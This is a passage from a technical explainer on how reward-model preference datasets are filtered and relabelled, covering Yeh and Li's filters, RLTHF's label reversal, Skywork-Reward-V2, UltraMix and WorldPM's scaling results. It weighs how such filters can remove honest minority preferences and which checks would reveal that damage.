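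Reversing the same pairs was worse than removing them on every dataset, and worse than doing nothing on three of the four. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs flagged in HelpSteer2, they found many bad prompts, such as bare greetings or requests to describe products without information about them. Neither response to such a prompt is worth learning from, so reversing the label doesn't help. Some of the flagged labels were correct.

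GPT-4o was weak at removing pairs in which both responses suggested something harmful. It still had to pick one response, so it kept about half of these pairs. The six reward models tended to disagree on them, which made removal more likely.

The method in the last row of the table doesn't use the labels, yet it beat the full dataset three times out of four. A policy can therefore improve after filtering even if the filter is bad at finding wrong labels, so any gains in the other rows may not come from removing them.

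The best share of pairs to remove also varied by dataset. One method removed the pairs with the lowest average margins across eight reward models trained on the dataset itself. On UltraFeedback, the policy's reward fell steadily as the share removed rose from 10% to 40%, while on HH-RLHF it was highest at 30%. Yeh and Li recommend removing 20% to 30%, but their results support this only for some datasets.

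### The reversed labels in RLTHF

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) try to get the benefit of a fully human-labeled dataset from a small number of human labels. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The researchers then sort the pairs by reward margin. They keep GPT-4o's labels where the margin is large and positive, reverse those where it is strongly negative, and have people label pairs just above this lowest group. The next reward model trains on the kept labels and four copies of each human label. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

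With human labels on only 6% of HH-RLHF and 7% of TL;DR, the reward model's accuracy rose from about 75% to 90% on HH-RLHF and from 79% to 88% on TL;DR. These accuracies were measured against altered labels, so they aren't directly comparable with the roughly 70% that other reward models reach on HH-RLHF. The researchers had trained a reward model on the original human labels, then reversed every label that differed from its prediction, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They used the reversed datasets as the truth in all the experiments and as the source of the "human" labels.

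Reversing the labels that disagree with the reward model makes every label match that model's choice. The reported accuracy therefore measures how well one reward model imitates another, and nobody collected new human judgments. The results do show that choosing which pairs to label works better than picking them at random, because both methods used the same source of labels.

In a more informative test of the reversal itself, the team trained policies with DPO on the original and the reversed labels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their responses with those of the model before DPO. Reversal raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. With about 4,000 test prompts per dataset, the HH-RLHF gain is too large to be chance, but the TL;DR gain could be. The HH-RLHF result fits the earlier evidence that many of its labels are wrong. It could also mean that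 the reversed labels are closer to how Claude rates responses, and only human judges could settle which explanation is right.

The four approaches differ in almost every detail:

| Approach | Judge | When a pair fails | Share affected | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Two reward models and several language models, guided by human labels | The label fails the consistency checks | 35% discarded, some later reversed | Reward model scores 79.0 instead of 72.2 after eight rounds, or 83.0 with reversed pairs |
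| UltraMix | FsfairX for responses, Llama-3.3-70B for prompts | The rejected response scores higher, the chosen one scores low or the prompt is poor | 30% smaller than TuluDPO | Policies gain 2.1 and 2.5 points on average |
| Yeh and Li's best method | Six public reward models | More than half contradict the label | Varies by dataset | Policy reward rises on all four datasets |
| RLTHF's reversal | A reward model trained on the same labels | The margin is negative | 25% and 20% reversed | Win rate rises by 4.7 and 0.8 points |

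### Filters that remove honest labels

A filter of this kind treats any label its model can't predict as an error. In the earlier example of two correct answers about South Africa's president, 60 people in 100 prefer the short one. A reward model trained on all 100 votes gives the short answer a 60% chance of being preferred. If developers then remove every label that contradicts the model's prediction, they remove all 40 votes for the careful answer. A new reward model trained on the remaining votes would learn that everyone prefers the short answer, although none of the 100 labels was a mistake.

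Filtering by the model's score also removes correct labels on pairs the model ranks wrongly, such as the long sums, because the score alone can't distinguish these labels from wrong ones. The next reward model is then even less likely to learn to tell the sums apart.

Skywork's pipeline is less circular than the others because its gold reward model learned from human judgments. But the human annotators followed guidelines drafted by language models, prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. The developers acknowledge that not all discarded pairs were wrong or useless, and that they didn't have the budget to verify the reversed pairs thoroughly. The LLM-jp-4 pipeline from 2026 uses a language model's scores to create the labels in the first place, so it has no earlier human choices that could reveal the model's mistakes.

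#### Checks that would reveal the damage

The most direct check is to show people a random sample of the removed pairs, as Skywork's developers did, without telling them what the filter decided. This works best when several people judge each pair. The 92% agreement with reversed labels could arise if people unanimously agreed with the reversed label on 84% of the pairs and were evenly divided on the other 16%. The reversed labels would then contradict half of the people on the divided pairs. A developer who finds many divided pairs could keep them with all their votes.

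Another check is to remove the same number of pairs as the filter did, but at random, and train on what is left. The main comparisons by Djuhera and colleagues and by Yeh and Li don't include this baseline. The baseline matters because Qi and colleagues found that a random tenth of the earlier Skywork data trained a better policy than the full set.

Developers should also test the policy with a judge that has little in common with the filter. A reward model not used in the filtering can still share the filter's biases. Yeh and Li chose their six voters from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard, whose best models have much in common, and the reward model that scored their policies belongs to the same family. Part of the improvement could therefore reflect biases that the voters and the scorer share. The mathematics, code and knowledge tests that Djuhera and colleagues used avoid this problem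 because they have correct answers. For the same reason, they can't show whether a filter has removed a minority's preferences.

None of these checks gives the filter's exact error rate. Yeh and Li note that without correct labels they can't count how many bad pairs a method missed or how many good ones it removed. Somebody would have to verify part of a public dataset by hand and release the results to make those counts possible.

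### Whether more data helps with matters of taste

If filtering removes much of a dataset, developers may hope to compensate by using more data. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how much this can help. They made 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, by taking two answers to the same question and treating the one with more net votes as chosen. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs and measured the loss on other preference datasets as training went on.

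The loss fell steadily on tests where one answer contained a planted error or missed the point. Only the largest model's loss fell consistently on mathematics, code and knowledge. The loss on subjective preferences, tested with Chatbot Arena votes, HelpSteer2 ratings and labels from GPT-4, soon stopped falling and sometimes rose.

The researchers conclude from this that subjective preferences show no scaling trend. That holds in their experiment, but the training data came from people voting on technical answers, while the tests measured what other people, or GPT-4, liked in a chatbot. More training votes might not improve predictions of those different preferences. Divided opinions also limit how low the loss can go. If 70% of people prefer one answer and 30% prefer the other on every question, even a perfect model can't get its loss below 0.61.

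Style explains part of the result. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of StackExchange pairs when the chosen answer was longer, but on only 57% when it was shorter. With more data, it relied less on length and got better at pairs where the chosen answer was shorter. Relying less on length is an improvement, but it lowers the score on a test whose annotators like long answers. Wang and colleagues corrected for this by adding length, lists, headings and bold text to the prediction, with weights fitted to each test. The 72-billion-parameter model then beat the 7-billion one on two of the three subjective tests, but more training data still didn't help.

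Results from *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggest that well-chosen data can improve accuracy on subjective preferences. On a test made from Arena votes, its 8-billion-parameter model trained on 26 million curated pairs was right 77.3% of the time, while no earlier open reward model in the comparison exceeded 64.2%. A version trained with additional pairs whose labels had been reversed reached 79.8%. The training pool probably included other Arena votes, which would make this test easier. The published scaling curves average several benchmarks, so they don't show how accuracy on subjective preferences changed as the dataset grew.

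The forum votes also helped somewhat with matters of taste. Wang and colleagues trained their 7- and 72-billion-parameter models further on ordinary preference datasets. The models that had first been trained on StackExchange were 0.6 to 1.9 points more accurate on Arena votes than those that hadn't, and 1.3 to 8.6 points more accurate on pairs of code answers.
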